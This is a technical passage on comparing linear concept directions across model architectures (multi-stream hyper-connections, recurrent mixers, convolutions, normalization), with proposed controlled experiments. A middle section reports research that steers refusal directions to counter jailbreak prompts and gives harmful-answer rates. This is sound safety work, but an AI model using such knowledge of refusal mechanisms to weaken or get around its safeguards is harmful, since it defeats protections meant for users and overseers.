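The dominant stream changed with depth. For reading, it was stream 0 or 1 at 32 of the 44 sites in layers 0–21, and stream 2 or 3 at 36 of the 42 sites in layers 22–42. At 38% of all sites, the layer wrote mainly to a different stream from the one it mainly read. A per-stream direction taken from stream 0 at layer 10 could therefore be almost irrelevant at layer 30, even if the concept it represents remained just as important.

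Even when the effective number of streams is two, the other two still contribute. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the two largest write weights for each token and rescaled them to preserve their sum, perplexity rose by 14%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 95.75% to 58.15%, while accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did not change. Keeping three weights did little harm on any test. An ablation could likewise spare general knowledge but damage some other ability, so the experimenter should check for side effects on several kinds of task.

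When Zhao and colleagues replaced H_res with the identity in a finished model, perplexity rose by 41.4% if they changed layers 0–21 but by only 1.9% if they changed layers 22–42. Alimaskina and colleagues, who trained new models instead, found that mixing hardly matters. Both results can hold, because a network can come to depend on its early mixing matrices even if it could have learned to do without them. Zhang and colleagues' 15-billion-parameter models support this reading, since the ones trained without mixing had almost the same loss as the ones trained with it. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) also reports uneven mixing when mHC is added during fine-tuning, with some layers mixing all the streams and others hardly any.

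### What this means for small experiments

The three studies cannot establish that small models collapse onto one stream and large ones do not, because their models differ in training length, data, optimizer and the exact form of hyper-connections as well as in size. Alimaskina and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues also looked mainly at weights and activations, whereas *Ablate and Rescue* measured effects on the output, and a stream with small activations and weights can still have a large effect on the output. Running the same measurements on all three models would show how much of the disagreement comes from differences between the models.

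Still, the earlier proposal to train 150-million-parameter models on 3 billion tokens is closest to the setting in which Alimaskina and colleagues found collapse. If the mHC arm collapses too, its directions will probably resemble the baseline's because the model has nearly returned to a single stream. That resemblance would be a poor basis for predicting what happens in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The experimenter should report the effective number of streams for every seed and repeat the rescue test on at least one seed. A match between the arms is much stronger evidence if several streams affect the output.

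Alimaskina and colleagues also reduced collapse with Learned Stream Scaling, which multiplies each initial copy of the embedding by its own learned vector, whose entries start near 1, so that the streams are never exactly identical. This made the streams' lengths more even and lowered the smaller model's perplexity from 26.22 to 25.65. Using more streams also helped, though even with 16 the division of activity was far from equal. An extra arm with Learned Stream Scaling would test whether directions change when the model spreads its activity over more streams. This arm differs from the mHC arm only in how the streams begin, so comparing the two is cleaner than comparing either with the baseline.

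Knowing how much stream use varies between training runs would also be useful. Alimaskina and colleagues trained the smaller model with five seeds, and the standard deviation of the final loss was only about 0.0009. They did not report whether all five runs collapsed to the same degree. Runs with nearly equal losses might still distribute a concept over their streams quite differently.

The proposed runs need modest compute. Alimaskina and colleagues trained the smaller model in about six hours on an H200. Scaling that time by parameters and tokens gives about 17 hours for one proposed run and under 90 for a five-seed arm.

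None of the three studies compares linear directions in a multi-stream model with those in a matched single-stream one. *Ablate and Rescue* and Zhao and colleagues each examined one model, and Alimaskina and colleagues compared versions of mHC with each other. Xie and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues trained matched single-stream baselines, but they compared the models on loss, benchmark scores, stability and speed.

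## Changing the token mixer or adding local convolution

Replacing attention with a recurrent mixer keeps a single residual stream, so experimenters can ablate and steer a direction exactly as in the baseline. However, information moves between positions differently. A concept that the baseline represents at the last token of the prompt may appear one token later in another model, and a vector added at one position may affect neighbouring positions more or less strongly. Experimenters can also extract directions from each mixer's own internal activations.

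### How the mixers move information

An attention layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v for each position. To update position t, it compares q_t with the key of every position s up to t, turns the scores into weights a_ts that sum to one, and adds

W_O Σ_s a_ts v_s

to the residual stream, where W_O is a learned matrix called the output projection. The model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so position 500 can draw directly on position 3.

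A Mamba layer keeps a state of fixed size instead. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, describe its steps:

1. Project the layer's input to a larger number of channels, and make a second projection to use as a gate.
2. In each channel, run a short convolution over the current position and the three before it, then apply a nonlinear function.
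3. Run the selective scan.
4. Multiply the result by the gate.
5. Project back to the width of the residual stream and add the result to it.

For one channel with input u_t, the scan computes

h_t = exp(−Δ_t a) h_{t−1} + Δ_t B_t u_t,

y_t = C_t·h_t + D u_t.

Here h is the recurrent state, a short list of numbers for each channel, and a and D are learned constants. The step size Δ_t, the input weights B_t and the readout weights C_t all depend on the current input, which is why the scan is called selective. A larger step size makes the layer keep less of its old state and store more of the new token. With a = 1, a step size of 0.1 keeps 90% of the state, and a step size of 2 keeps 14%.

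Gated DeltaNet's state is a matrix that links keys to values. At each token, the layer shrinks the matrix slightly, looks up the value it returns for the new key, and adds a fraction of the difference between the new value and the returned one. For example, if the matrix returns 3, the new value is 5 and the fraction is 0.5, the stored value becomes 4, ignoring the shrinkage. Gated linear attention adds the whole new value without a lookup, so the stored value would become 8.

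A short local convolution is the simplest mixer. It computes a weighted sum of the vectors at a position and the few positions before it. Its weights are the same for every text, whereas attention weights depend on the text.

| Mixer | Write site | What it keeps from earlier positions |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Attention output, after W_O | Keys and values of every earlier token |
| Mamba | Block output | State h, and the last three inputs to the convolution |
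| Gated DeltaNet | Output of the recurrent module | Key–value matrix, and usually recent convolution inputs |
| RWKV | Time-mix output | Recurrent state, and the previous token |
| Short convolution | None of its own, if it sits inside another layer | The last three positions |

All these designs have a residual stream, so it is the natural place for the main comparison. They differ in how many times each block writes to it. A transformer block writes twice, once from its token mixer and once from its MLP. An RWKV block also writes twice, and its channel-mix module plays a similar role to the MLP. A pure Mamba block writes only once. If the experimenter searches these write sites for the best direction, every arm should get the same number of candidates.

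### Steering the stream and steering the state

Paulo and colleagues expected recurrent models to be easier to steer than transformers, because a recurrent model compresses all its earlier input into one state. But steering had somewhat smaller effects in Mamba and RWKV-v5 than in transformers, though it was steadier in RWKV-v5 than in Llama-2, where stronger steering sometimes had less effect.

They then steered the recurrent state itself. They averaged the state over answers that showed a behaviour and over answers that did not, then added the difference to the state. This changed behaviour in both recurrent models. In one RWKV-v5 demonstration, they computed the vector from a single pair of prompts, "Use French" and "Write in English", and added it once, at the last token before the reply. The model then wrote its story about dogs in French.

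Steering the residual stream and the state together changed behaviour only slightly more than steering one alone, and always by less than the sum of the two separate effects. For Mamba's survival-instinct behaviour, the combination did slightly worse. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the two methods overlap because the state takes its input from the stream, so steering the stream already changes the state.

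The effects of the two methods also change differently over time. Suppose the state keeps 90% of its contents at each token. A vector added to the state once shrinks to 35% of its size after 10 tokens and to 0.5% after 50. A vector added to the stream at every position keeps entering the state, so its contribution builds up and approaches ten times that of a single input. In Gated DeltaNet, a vector added to the state should fade even faster whenever the model writes to the same key, because the layer's update partly corrects the addition as an error.

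A transformer has no fixed-size state like those of recurrent models. The nearest equivalent to steering that state would be editing the transformer's stored keys and values, but there is no obvious way to match the strength of the two interventions. State steering is therefore most useful for comparing recurrent models with each other, such as Mamba with Gated DeltaNet.

### Where to estimate the direction

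Bosco and Srinivasan argue that a refusal direction must come from the write site, but that experimenters can add it either there or to the residual stream. They tested two Falcon state-space models, three transformers (Llama-3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5), the recurrent RWKV-6 and the hybrid Zamba2, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Linear probes were trained on each part of the scan in Falcon-Mamba to separate harmful from harmless prompts with matched wording. Their AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, was 0.79 for the input weights B, 0.78 for the readout weights C, 0.95 for the step size Δ and 0.99 for the mixer output, compared with 0.54 for surface features alone. Harm could also be read from the step size in five base Mamba models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters, with AUROCs from 0.89 to 0.99, so the small models in a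 matched experiment should be able to represent such concepts too.

Mamba's step size has no counterpart in attention. It carries information relevant to refusal, but refusal does not depend on it. When Bosco and Srinivasan replaced the step size with a constant, the model refused 23 of 24 harmful prompts, compared with 22 before, and the probe on the mixer output was just as accurate.

The evidence for the write site comes from steering rather than probes alone, since a probe on Llama-3.1's residual stream scored 1.00. Bosco and Srinivasan took jailbreak prompts that got harmful answers from Falcon-Mamba and Mistral 98% of the time, and added a refusal direction to make the models refuse again. The table shows the percentage of answers that an automated judge still rated harmful.

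| Direction estimated at | Direction added at | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write site | Write site | 6 | 15 |
| Write site | Residual stream | 6 | 23 |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100 | 48 |

The first two rows are only weak evidence that the place of application does not matter. In Mamba, they had to match because a block only adds its output y to the stream x, and x + (y + αr) equals (x + y) + αr, as Bosco and Srinivasan acknowledge. Mistral provides a real test, because an MLP comes between the two places. With 100 prompts per row, however, the 95% interval for its 8-point difference runs from about −3 to 19 points, so a moderate effect of location remains possible.

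RWKV-6 does not fit the claim well. Adding a refusal direction to the time-mix output, scaled to a quarter of the activation's length there, reduced harmful answers from 47.5% to 17.5%. Adding a direction taken from the time-mix output to the residual stream did almost nothing, even though the vector was up to about 19 times as long. The stream's own refusal direction also had no effect at four times the length of the stream's activations, and the text stayed coherent, although an edit that large would normally ruin it. An experimenter should check that the edit reached the next block, for example by confirming that the next-token probabilities changed, before concluding that the residual stream is inert.

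The third row of the table is the main evidence that directions from the residual stream fail, but its weakness is that Bosco and Srinivasan used the same α in all three rows and had tuned it for the write-site direction. The 100% for Falcon-Mamba mostly reflects repetitive nonsense, which the judge counted as harmful. When they halved α in a separate sweep, the rate for the residual direction fell to 41%. They tried no lower value in that sweep.

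They also ran a finer sweep with 40 prompts per setting, adding both directions to the residual stream at 2% to 25% of the activation's length. The next table gives the lowest percentage of harmful answers among settings where at least 85% of the text stayed coherent.

| | No steering | Residual direction | Write-site direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 100 | 82.5 | 70 |
| Mistral | 100 | 67.5 | 60 |
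| Llama-3.1 | 27.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

The write-site direction did better in two models and worse in the third, but none of the differences exceeds the noise expected with 40 prompts. The sweep is also hard to reconcile with the first table, where adding the write-site direction to Falcon-Mamba's stream left only 6% of answers harmful. The size of the effect evidently depends heavily on protocol details.

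Reply length is one such detail, because the write-site direction also breaks down when replies get longer. Bosco and Srinivasan tuned the dose on replies of 64 tokens. When they let Falcon-Mamba write 256 tokens, only 10.5% of replies to the jailbreak prompts stayed coherent at the tuned dose, and no other dose they tried both kept the text coherent and restored refusal.

### How the two directions are related

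The output of a single layer and the accumulated stream are closely connected. The stream at layer l is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers, and a difference between averages is linear. If d_0 is the difference-in-means for the embeddings and d_k the one at write site k, the direction in the residual stream is

r_l = d_0 + d_1 + … + d_{l−1}.

A residual direction is therefore the sum of all the write-site directions before it. Suppose earlier layers have contributed a difference of (3, 0), reflecting the topic of the prompts, and the current layer adds (0, 2), reflecting the decision to refuse. The write-site direction is (0, 2), and the residual direction after the layer is (3, 2). Their cosine similarity is 0.55, and moving activations along the residual direction would change the topic component more than the refusal component.

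This could explain much of what Bosco and Srinivasan found. They averaged activations over the prompt tokens and computed the directions from harmful requests and ordinary instructions not matched for topic. The words in the two sets differ, so d_0 and the contributions of the early layers are probably large. Both enter the residual direction in full but are absent from the output of a later layer.

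Arditi and colleagues' residual directions, by contrast, did induce refusal. These directions came from template tokens, whose embeddings cancel, so d_0 is zero. They also added the best of many candidates at one layer, whereas Bosco and Srinivasan usually steered eight layers at once. Given these differences, the two studies may not conflict.

Further experiments by Bosco and Srinivasan suggest that a direction from a single layer's output works even when that layer does not mix tokens. In Mistral, steering at the MLP output reduced harmful answers from 100% to 0%, and the text stayed coherent. In Falcon-Mamba, steering only the term D u_t, which bypasses the recurrent state, reduced harmful answers from 100% to 17.5% but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 13% to 43%. Steering the raw input to the mixer was much worse. At the strength that reduced harmful answers to 57.5%, the model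 refused every harmless prompt.

Ablation is more sensitive to location than steering is. If the stream has a component of 5 along r and the next layer adds 1, ablating r from that layer's output leaves 5, while ablating it from the stream afterwards leaves 0. The two operations are equivalent only if the experimenter removes r from the embedding and from every layer's output. An experimenter who ablates at selected write sites in one arm and throughout the stream in another would compare interventions of very different strength.

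### A test that could settle it

A matched test would estimate four directions in every seed of every arm. Two would come from the write site and two from the residual stream, with one of each pair taken at the last template token and the other averaged over the prompt. The experimenter would add each direction to the residual stream at the same single layer, so that differences in their effects could not come from where they were added. The experimenter would use the selection prompts to choose a dose for each direction from the same wide grid, then test that dose on new prompts, with replies long enough to reveal any breakdown in the text.

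If the residual direction fails only when averaged over the prompt, the averaging caused the failure. If it also fails at the template token in every arm, the write site is a better place to estimate a direction, regardless of architecture. If the residual direction works with attention but fails with a recurrent mixer, the advantage of the write site depends on the architecture. The results so far give little support for this last possibility, since the residual direction also did worse in Mistral.

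The bird refusal would suit this test because its four kinds of prompt let the experimenter subtract the topic. If topic explains the failure of residual directions, the gap between the two sites should shrink after the subtraction. Every arm should also refuse reliably. Bosco and Srinivasan could read harm almost perfectly from Codestral-Mamba, a Mamba-2 model for writing code, but no dose made it refuse while keeping its text coherent. They attribute this to light safety training, since the model rarely refuses anything.

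Until someone runs such a test, experimenters should report both directions. This takes little extra compute, because one pass through the model provides the activations for both.

### Canon layers

Attention is an inefficient way to get information from the previous token. Suppose a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, and the model should predict "B". Attending from the second "A" to the first is not enough, because the first "A" comes before "B" and its position contains no information about what follows. A transformer usually solves this with two layers, where the first copies "A" into the position of "B" and the second searches for it there.

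Allen-Zhu designed Canon layers to do the copying more cheaply. Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* defines them as

h'_t = h_t + w_0 ⊙ h_t + w_1 ⊙ h_{t−1} + w_2 ⊙ h_{t−2} + w_3 ⊙ h_{t−3},

where ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates, so each coordinate has its own four weights. A Canon layer can go in four places in a transformer block: before attention (A), on the queries, keys and values (B), before the MLP (C), or inside the MLP (D). In a test of copying 500 tokens, a one-layer transformer needed a width of at least 128. With Canon layers, 16 was enough.

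The largest gains came on the synthetic reasoning tasks. On one version of Depo, which tests following a chain of links, an ordinary transformer scored almost zero at four steps, while one with Canon layers scored over 50% at eight. Models with Canon layers also stored 10–15% more factual knowledge and handled arithmetic expressions about 30% longer. Adding the layers to gated linear attention raised the number of steps it could follow on Depo from one to four. Even Canon layers with fixed random weights helped noticeably, which suggests that much of the benefit comes just from having neighbouring tokens available.

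Allen-Zhu reports that Canon layers add only 0.07–0.15% to the size of the 1.3- to 8-billion-parameter transformers in Part 4.2 and, in an optimized implementation, make training steps 2–3% slower. Two much larger open models, Inkling (975 billion parameters) and Marin 535B-A23B, have since added short convolutions. Local convolution is therefore worth including as an experimental arm even for a researcher who cares only about transformers.

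### How a convolution spreads a direction across positions

Consider a Canon layer before attention, with invented weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for the current position and the three before it. To keep the arithmetic simple, every coordinate has the same weights, and the example leaves out normalization. Someone adds a vector v to the stream at position 10 only. The attention layer then receives the following extra amounts:

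| Position | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v added at position 10 only | 1.2v | 0.4v | 0.2v | 0.1v | 0 |
| v added from position 10 onwards | 1.2v | 1.6v | 1.8v | 1.9v | 1.9v |

In the first row, an edit at one position affects the next three positions before attention is applied. In the second row, the dose grows by more than half between positions 10 and 13. A baseline without the convolution would receive exactly 1v at each steered position, so the same α gives a different dose in the two arms. Attention also carries edits to later positions, but the amount depends on the text and may be close to zero for a given neighbour.

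In a trained model, the leaked vector can also point in a different direction, because each coordinate has its own weights. If v = (1, 1) and the weights for the previous position are 0.4 and −0.1, the next position receives (0.4, −0.1), whose cosine with v is 0.51.

Reading a direction involves the same mixing. Let the activations at the last four positions have components of 4, 0, 1 and 2 along r, with the last token at 2. After the convolution, the last token has

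1.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.2.

A direction extracted after the convolution partly describes the preceding tokens. If the prompts end with a single full stop, the convolution mixes in the last words of each sentence, and difference-in-means may pick up those words. A fixed ending of at least four tokens, such as "Overall, the film was", prevents this for a single convolution. Stacked convolutions reach further back, but by then the model has also processed the words in between.

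Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found such a shift in a real model. They gave Mamba-370m short texts that name three friends, such as Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, and stop just before saying whom Lauren and Isaac are giving a necklace to. The right continuation is "Lucas". Layer 39 of 48 was crucial, and in that layer information about each name entered the recurrent state one position after the name itself.

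Either an earlier layer or layer 39's own convolution could have moved the names. To find out which, they replaced the inputs to each of the convolution's four taps with activations from a sentence with different names. The tap that reads the previous position had the large effect, so the convolution was responsible. They could also make the model answer with a different name by editing the input to this layer's scan. This suggests that the names have linear directions there, though the directions differed between a name's first and second appearance.

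If an experimenter read Mamba's scan and a transformer's attention at the name's position, the concept could seem missing from Mamba. The residual stream is less vulnerable because the shift happens inside the layer. It is still sensible to include the next few positions among the candidates and to use the same candidates in every arm.

To make doses comparable, the experimenter can run the same prompts with and without steering and take the difference in the layer's input after any convolution. The dose is the component of this difference along r, divided by the length of the unsteered input. The experimenter can then adjust α in each arm until these ratios match.

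### Replacing attention usually changes two things

Nearly all the recurrent mixers in these comparisons include a convolution. In Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu notes that Mamba, gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet apply one right after their input projections. RWKV has a simpler version, token shift, which blends each token with the one before it. Replacing attention with any of these mixers therefore both changes the long-range mixer and adds local mixing. The same is true of Olmo Hybrid if its Gated DeltaNet layers keep the usual convolution.

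The added convolution can matter more than the mixer. When Allen-Zhu removed the convolution from Mamba-2 in Part 4.1, performance dropped to the level of gated linear attention. In the larger runs of Part 4.2, Canon layers helped Mamba-2 only a little, even less than they helped Gated DeltaNet.

A two-by-two design can separate the effect of changing the token mixer from the effect of adding local convolution. The invented numbers here show how many points of accuracy a model loses on a sentiment task when its sentiment direction is ablated.

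| | No convolution | With convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 40 | 32 |
| Recurrent mixer | 41 | 33 |

An ordinary swap changes the mixer and the convolution together, so it compares only the top-left and bottom-right cells. From those two cells, the recurrent mixer would appear to make ablation 7 points less effective. The full table shows that the convolution lowers the effect by 8 points and the mixer raises it by 1.

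The convolution should be the same in both arms. Mamba's built-in convolution acts on its own internal channels and lacks the residual term h_t, so it has no exact equivalent in attention. One solution is to replace it with Canon layers at positions A and C in both arms, where the input width doesn't depend on the mixer. The recurrent arm then needs MLPs, as in Allen-Zhu's models. In Part 4.1, Canon layers outside the recurrent module often worked as well as the built-in convolution, so the replacement should not disadvantage the recurrent arm.

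The recurrent arm without the convolution will probably be a weak model, so the equal-loss comparison is especially important for it. If the budget covers only three arms, this is the one to leave out. The two arms with the convolution still differ only in the mixer, but without the fourth arm the experimenter cannot tell whether the convolution affects attention and the recurrent mixer differently.

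Transformers and recurrent models also differ in position encoding. Transformers usually need rotary encoding to represent token order, while recurrent mixers get the order from processing tokens in sequence. In Part 4.1, transformers with Canon layers and no position encoding often matched those with Canon layers and rotary encoding. An experimenter could therefore add an attention arm with Canon layers and no position encoding, and compare it with the recurrent arm. The baseline should keep its rotary encoding, because removing it from a transformer without Canon layers makes the model considerably worse.

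## Changing the normalization

In most recent transformers, every layer reads the residual stream through a normalization, which determines how much of an added vector the layer receives. If the normalization is replaced with a different one, the stream is still a plain sum, so the formulas for ablation and steering still apply. But the same steering vector can have a much larger effect in one arm than in another, and an experimenter could mistake this for a difference in the directions.

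### Three functions

For an activation x with d coordinates, the three functions to compare are

LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ1)/σ + b,

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ √d x/‖x‖,

DyT(x) = g ⊙ tanh(ax) + b.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinates, and 1 is the vector of all ones. The gain g and bias b are learned, with one number each per coordinate. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed the third function, Dynamic Tanh (DyT), as a replacement for the other two. Its scale a is a single learned number for each place the function appears, and tanh squashes every coordinate to between −1 and 1.

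*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) explains that subtracting the mean in LayerNorm removes the part of x that lies along the all-ones vector. If a steering vector points along all-ones, LayerNorm therefore removes it entirely before the next layer. The direction r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) would lose 65% of its squared length, but only because it has three coordinates. A random direction with 768 coordinates would lose about 0.13%.

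Trained models seem to make little use of the all-ones direction. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and measured the angle between the activations and the all-ones vector. The average was between 88° and 91° in six of them, including two Llama models that use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean. In GPT-2 XL the average was 101°, so about 4% of the squared length lies along the all-ones direction. The direction for a particular concept could still have a larger all-ones component, so it is worth computing the dot product of each extracted direction with the all-ones vector.

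RMSNorm without its gain only changes an activation's length, so the angles between activations stay the same. The gain stretches some coordinates more than others. In the two Llama models, it turned activations by 17° to 25° on average between the stream and the layer's input. Each normalization has its own gain, so a direction extracted after normalization would be specific to one layer input. The experimenter should therefore extract directions from the stream itself in every arm.

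### Unequal doses from the same vector

Suppose an experimenter adds a vector of length 20 to a perpendicular activation of length 100. The sum has length √(100² + 20²) ≈ 102, so the added vector's share of it is 20/102 ≈ 0.196. RMSNorm rescales every activation to the same length before applying the gain, so the next layer receives the added vector in this proportion. If the activation in a second model has length 400, the share falls to 0.050, and the same vector is about a quarter as strong there as in the first model. *Angular Steering* (2025) describes the effect as a rotation. Here the vector rotates the activation by 11.3° in the first model and 2.9° in the second.

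Differences in length between real models are often larger than this. Gupta and colleagues report average lengths from 12 in Llama-3-8B to 812 in GPT-Neo 1.3B. Pythia-1.4B averages only 78, although it has the same width and depth as GPT-Neo and also uses LayerNorm. A perpendicular vector of length 20 would have a share of 0.25 in Pythia and 0.025 in GPT-Neo. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) finds that an 8-billion-parameter Llama needed much smaller steering coefficients than a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, and suggests that Qwen's longer activations explain this. Setting steering strength relative to activation length, as *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) does, fixes the problem.

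Two interventions that rotate activations by the same angle can still have different effects if they change the activations' length differently. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, steered seven transformers while controlling angle and length separately. Under strong steering, making the steered activations 20% longer at the same angle reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the effect on the target behaviour by at most about 2.5 points. They suggest that a longer activation has more room for other information. A simpler explanation may be that the extra length stays in the stream even though the next layer's input is normalized, so the outputs of later layers change the stream's direction less. Experimenters should report how much steering lengthens the activations in each arm.

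Ablation avoids the dose problem because it removes the whole component along r, however long the activation is, but it has a side effect under RMSNorm. If an activation of length 100 has a component of 60 along r, ablation leaves a vector of length 80, and normalization then makes everything else 25% larger. The usual control of ablating a random direction would not reveal this effect, because it hardly shortens the activation. The experimenter can measure the effect by enlarging unablated activations by the same factor in every direction except r.

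### Dynamic Tanh and saturation

DyT treats each coordinate separately. With a = 0.5, adding 2 to both coordinates of the activation (0, 4) raises the first output from 0 to 0.76, but the second only from 0.96 to 0.995 because it was already near its limit. Adding the vector (2, 2) therefore changes the output by about (0.76, 0.03), which has a cosine of 0.74 with the original vector. With a different activation, adding the same vector would change the output in another direction. An experimenter could therefore find a good linear direction in the stream and still get erratic results when steering with it.

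How much this matters depends on how many coordinates are saturated. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) trained GPT-2-style models with DyT and measured the proportion of inputs for which |ax| exceeded 2. Beyond that point, a small change in the input affects the output less than 8% as much as it would at zero. The proportion was 49% in a 64-million-parameter model trained on a dataset of 1 million tokens, and 23% with 118 million tokens. Experimenters should report this proportion for every seed of a DyT arm.

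DyT also retains information about an activation's length, which RMSNorm discards. Doubling the length changes DyT's output but not RMSNorm's. Aparin and Gaintseva found that probes given only an activation's length could barely detect truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity, while probes given only its direction did about as well as probes given both. All their models use RMSNorm, which prevents a layer from using the length of its input, so the architecture may partly explain the result. Running length-only probes in a DyT arm would test this. If they detect a concept there but not in the baseline, normalization has affected how the model represents the concept.

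Matching a DyT arm to the baseline is harder than you would expect from the simple formula. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, and the losses with DyT and RMSNorm differed by at most 0.01, but they had to tune the starting value of a and added a learned scale after the embedding. At 64 million parameters and 118 million tokens, Verma found that DyT's validation loss was 18.8% higher than LayerNorm's. Doubling the number of training steps reduced the gap to about 11%, so slow learning was part of the reason. A run with 150 million parameters and 3 billion tokens lies between these two studies in scale, and will probably need the equal-loss comparison.

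Some DyT runs may fail to train. In Verma's Llama-style models, two of six runs hardly improved after initialization. Replacing SwiGLU, an MLP that multiplies two projections together, allowed all three seeds to converge. An experimenter could make the same replacement in every arm. Discarding failed seeds without reporting them would leave only the runs that trained successfully with DyT.

### Removing LayerNorm from a trained model

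Several studies have removed normalization after training instead. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) did this for all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced σ, which differs from token to token, with a fixed average, which makes the operation linear. Doing this everywhere at once ruined the model, so they changed one normalization at a time and fine-tuned between changes. They also added a training penalty for differences in σ between positions. As a control, they fine-tuned a copy of each model for the same number of steps with LayerNorm and without the penalty.

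| GPT-2 model | Loss with LayerNorm, fine-tuned | Loss without LayerNorm | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

These losses are on held-out text from the fine-tuning corpus. On The Pile, a broader corpus, the XL model without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130 because it failed catastrophically on a few unusual sequences. In a steering experiment, an average over a small set of prompts could hide the same problem.

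Removing LayerNorm improved one interpretability method but not another. Direct logit attribution estimates how much a component contributes directly to the output scores by treating the final normalization's scale as fixed. In GPT-2 Small, its average error was 49% of the size of the true effect, and without LayerNorm the error was zero. Without LayerNorm, adding a vector to the final residual stream also changes the scores by the same amount on every prompt. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to predict the effect of replacing an activation, did not become more accurate. The network's other nonlinear parts evidently limit its accuracy, and they would still complicate steering at earlier layers.

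Baroni and colleagues also found a mechanism that depends on normalization. A few "confidence neurons" in the last MLP of GPT-2 Medium adjust the confidence of the model's predictions by changing the scale in the final LayerNorm. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm, which was also overconfident. A direction for certainty might therefore lose its effect when the normalization changes, even if directions for sentiment or refusal do not.

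A model converted by removing LayerNorm is weaker evidence than one trained without it, because the converted model's directions formed while LayerNorm was in place, as with the removal of Olmo Hybrid's position encoding. Fine-tuning lasted only 300 to 800 steps, and the model learned to reproduce part of LayerNorm's effect by keeping its activations at similar lengths. In GPT-2 Medium, the activation at the first position normally grows to a length of about 3,600, but without LayerNorm it stayed between roughly 300 and 500.

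Converting a model and training one from scratch also lead to different losses. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removed all 25 normalizations from a model of about GPT-2's size, which raised the loss by only 0.0087. A model trained from scratch with a substitute called BandNorm ended with a loss 0.11 higher than the converted model's, although the converted model had received extra fine-tuning. Training with no substitute may not work. When Zhu and colleagues removed the tanh from DyT in image models and kept only the learned scale, training diverged. For a language model trained from scratch, DyT is probably the most practical way to do without normalization.

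Converted models are still useful for a first test that needs little compute, and Baroni and colleagues have released theirs. An experimenter could extract a sentiment direction from the original GPT-2, the fine-tuned control and the version without LayerNorm. The last two were fine-tuned only briefly from the original's weights, so the coordinates of all three models probably still correspond well enough to compare the directions by cosine. Baroni and colleagues did not make this comparison. A difference between the control and the version without LayerNorm could come from the penalty on σ as well as from removing LayerNorm.

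*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) gradually removes either all the LayerNorms or all except the last. When the last one stays, the losses are in the same range as those of Baroni and colleagues' models. If a direction still has its effect without the internal LayerNorms but loses it when the final one is also removed, the effect probably depends on how the model sets the scale of its output scores.

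### LayerNorm and RMSNorm as a control

Swapping LayerNorm and RMSNorm should change very little. At 64 million parameters, with two seeds, Verma measured validation losses of 9.384 for LayerNorm and 9.317 for RMSNorm on the 1-million-token dataset, 0.7% apart. On 118 million tokens, the losses were 3.631 and 3.635, about 0.1% apart.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect a small effect. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) shows that a transformer with LayerNorm on its layer inputs can be rewritten exactly with RMSNorm. The conversion subtracts the mean from the embeddings and from every layer's output, so the residual stream always has mean zero and LayerNorm's mean subtraction has no effect. An RMSNorm model can therefore compute anything that such a LayerNorm model can, if it keeps the bias terms.

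This suggests two controls. The first tests the measuring code and requires no extra training. The experimenter converts a trained LayerNorm model by the exact method, subtracts the mean from the steering vector, and steers both versions with the same α. The outputs must agree up to rounding error.

The other control is a full arm, trained from scratch with several seeds, that differs from the baseline only in swapping RMSNorm for LayerNorm or the reverse. It shows how much directions differ after a change that should hardly matter. In a hypothetical example, ablating a sentiment direction lowers accuracy by 30 points in the baseline, 26 in the control arm and 25 in a state-space arm. The five-point difference between the baseline and the state-space arm would be weak evidence that the mixer matters, because changing the normalization alone produced a four-point difference. If there is only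 enough compute for one normalization arm, this one is the best choice because it helps in interpreting every other arm.

A difference in the control arm would not necessarily indicate an error, because models with equal losses can have different geometry. Verma compared DyT models with LayerNorm models stopped at nearly the same loss, using effective rank, which measures how many directions the activations occupy. Activations spread evenly over exactly ten directions have an effective rank of 10. At 64 million parameters, the effective rank was 296 with LayerNorm and 198 with DyT, and at 124 million it was 441 and 296. The LayerNorm checkpoints were unfinished models from the middle of a learning-rate schedule, but their effective rank was about 50% higher, which is a large gap. Verma did not report effective rank for RMSNorm. Equal losses are a reason to expect little change from the swap,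 but the directions still have to be measured.

### Where the normalization sits

Changing the function is a different experiment from changing its position. With F for a layer's computation, the three common placements are

Pre-norm: x' = x + F(Norm(x)),

Post-norm: x' = Norm(x + F(x)),

Peri-norm: x' = x + Norm(F(Norm(x))).

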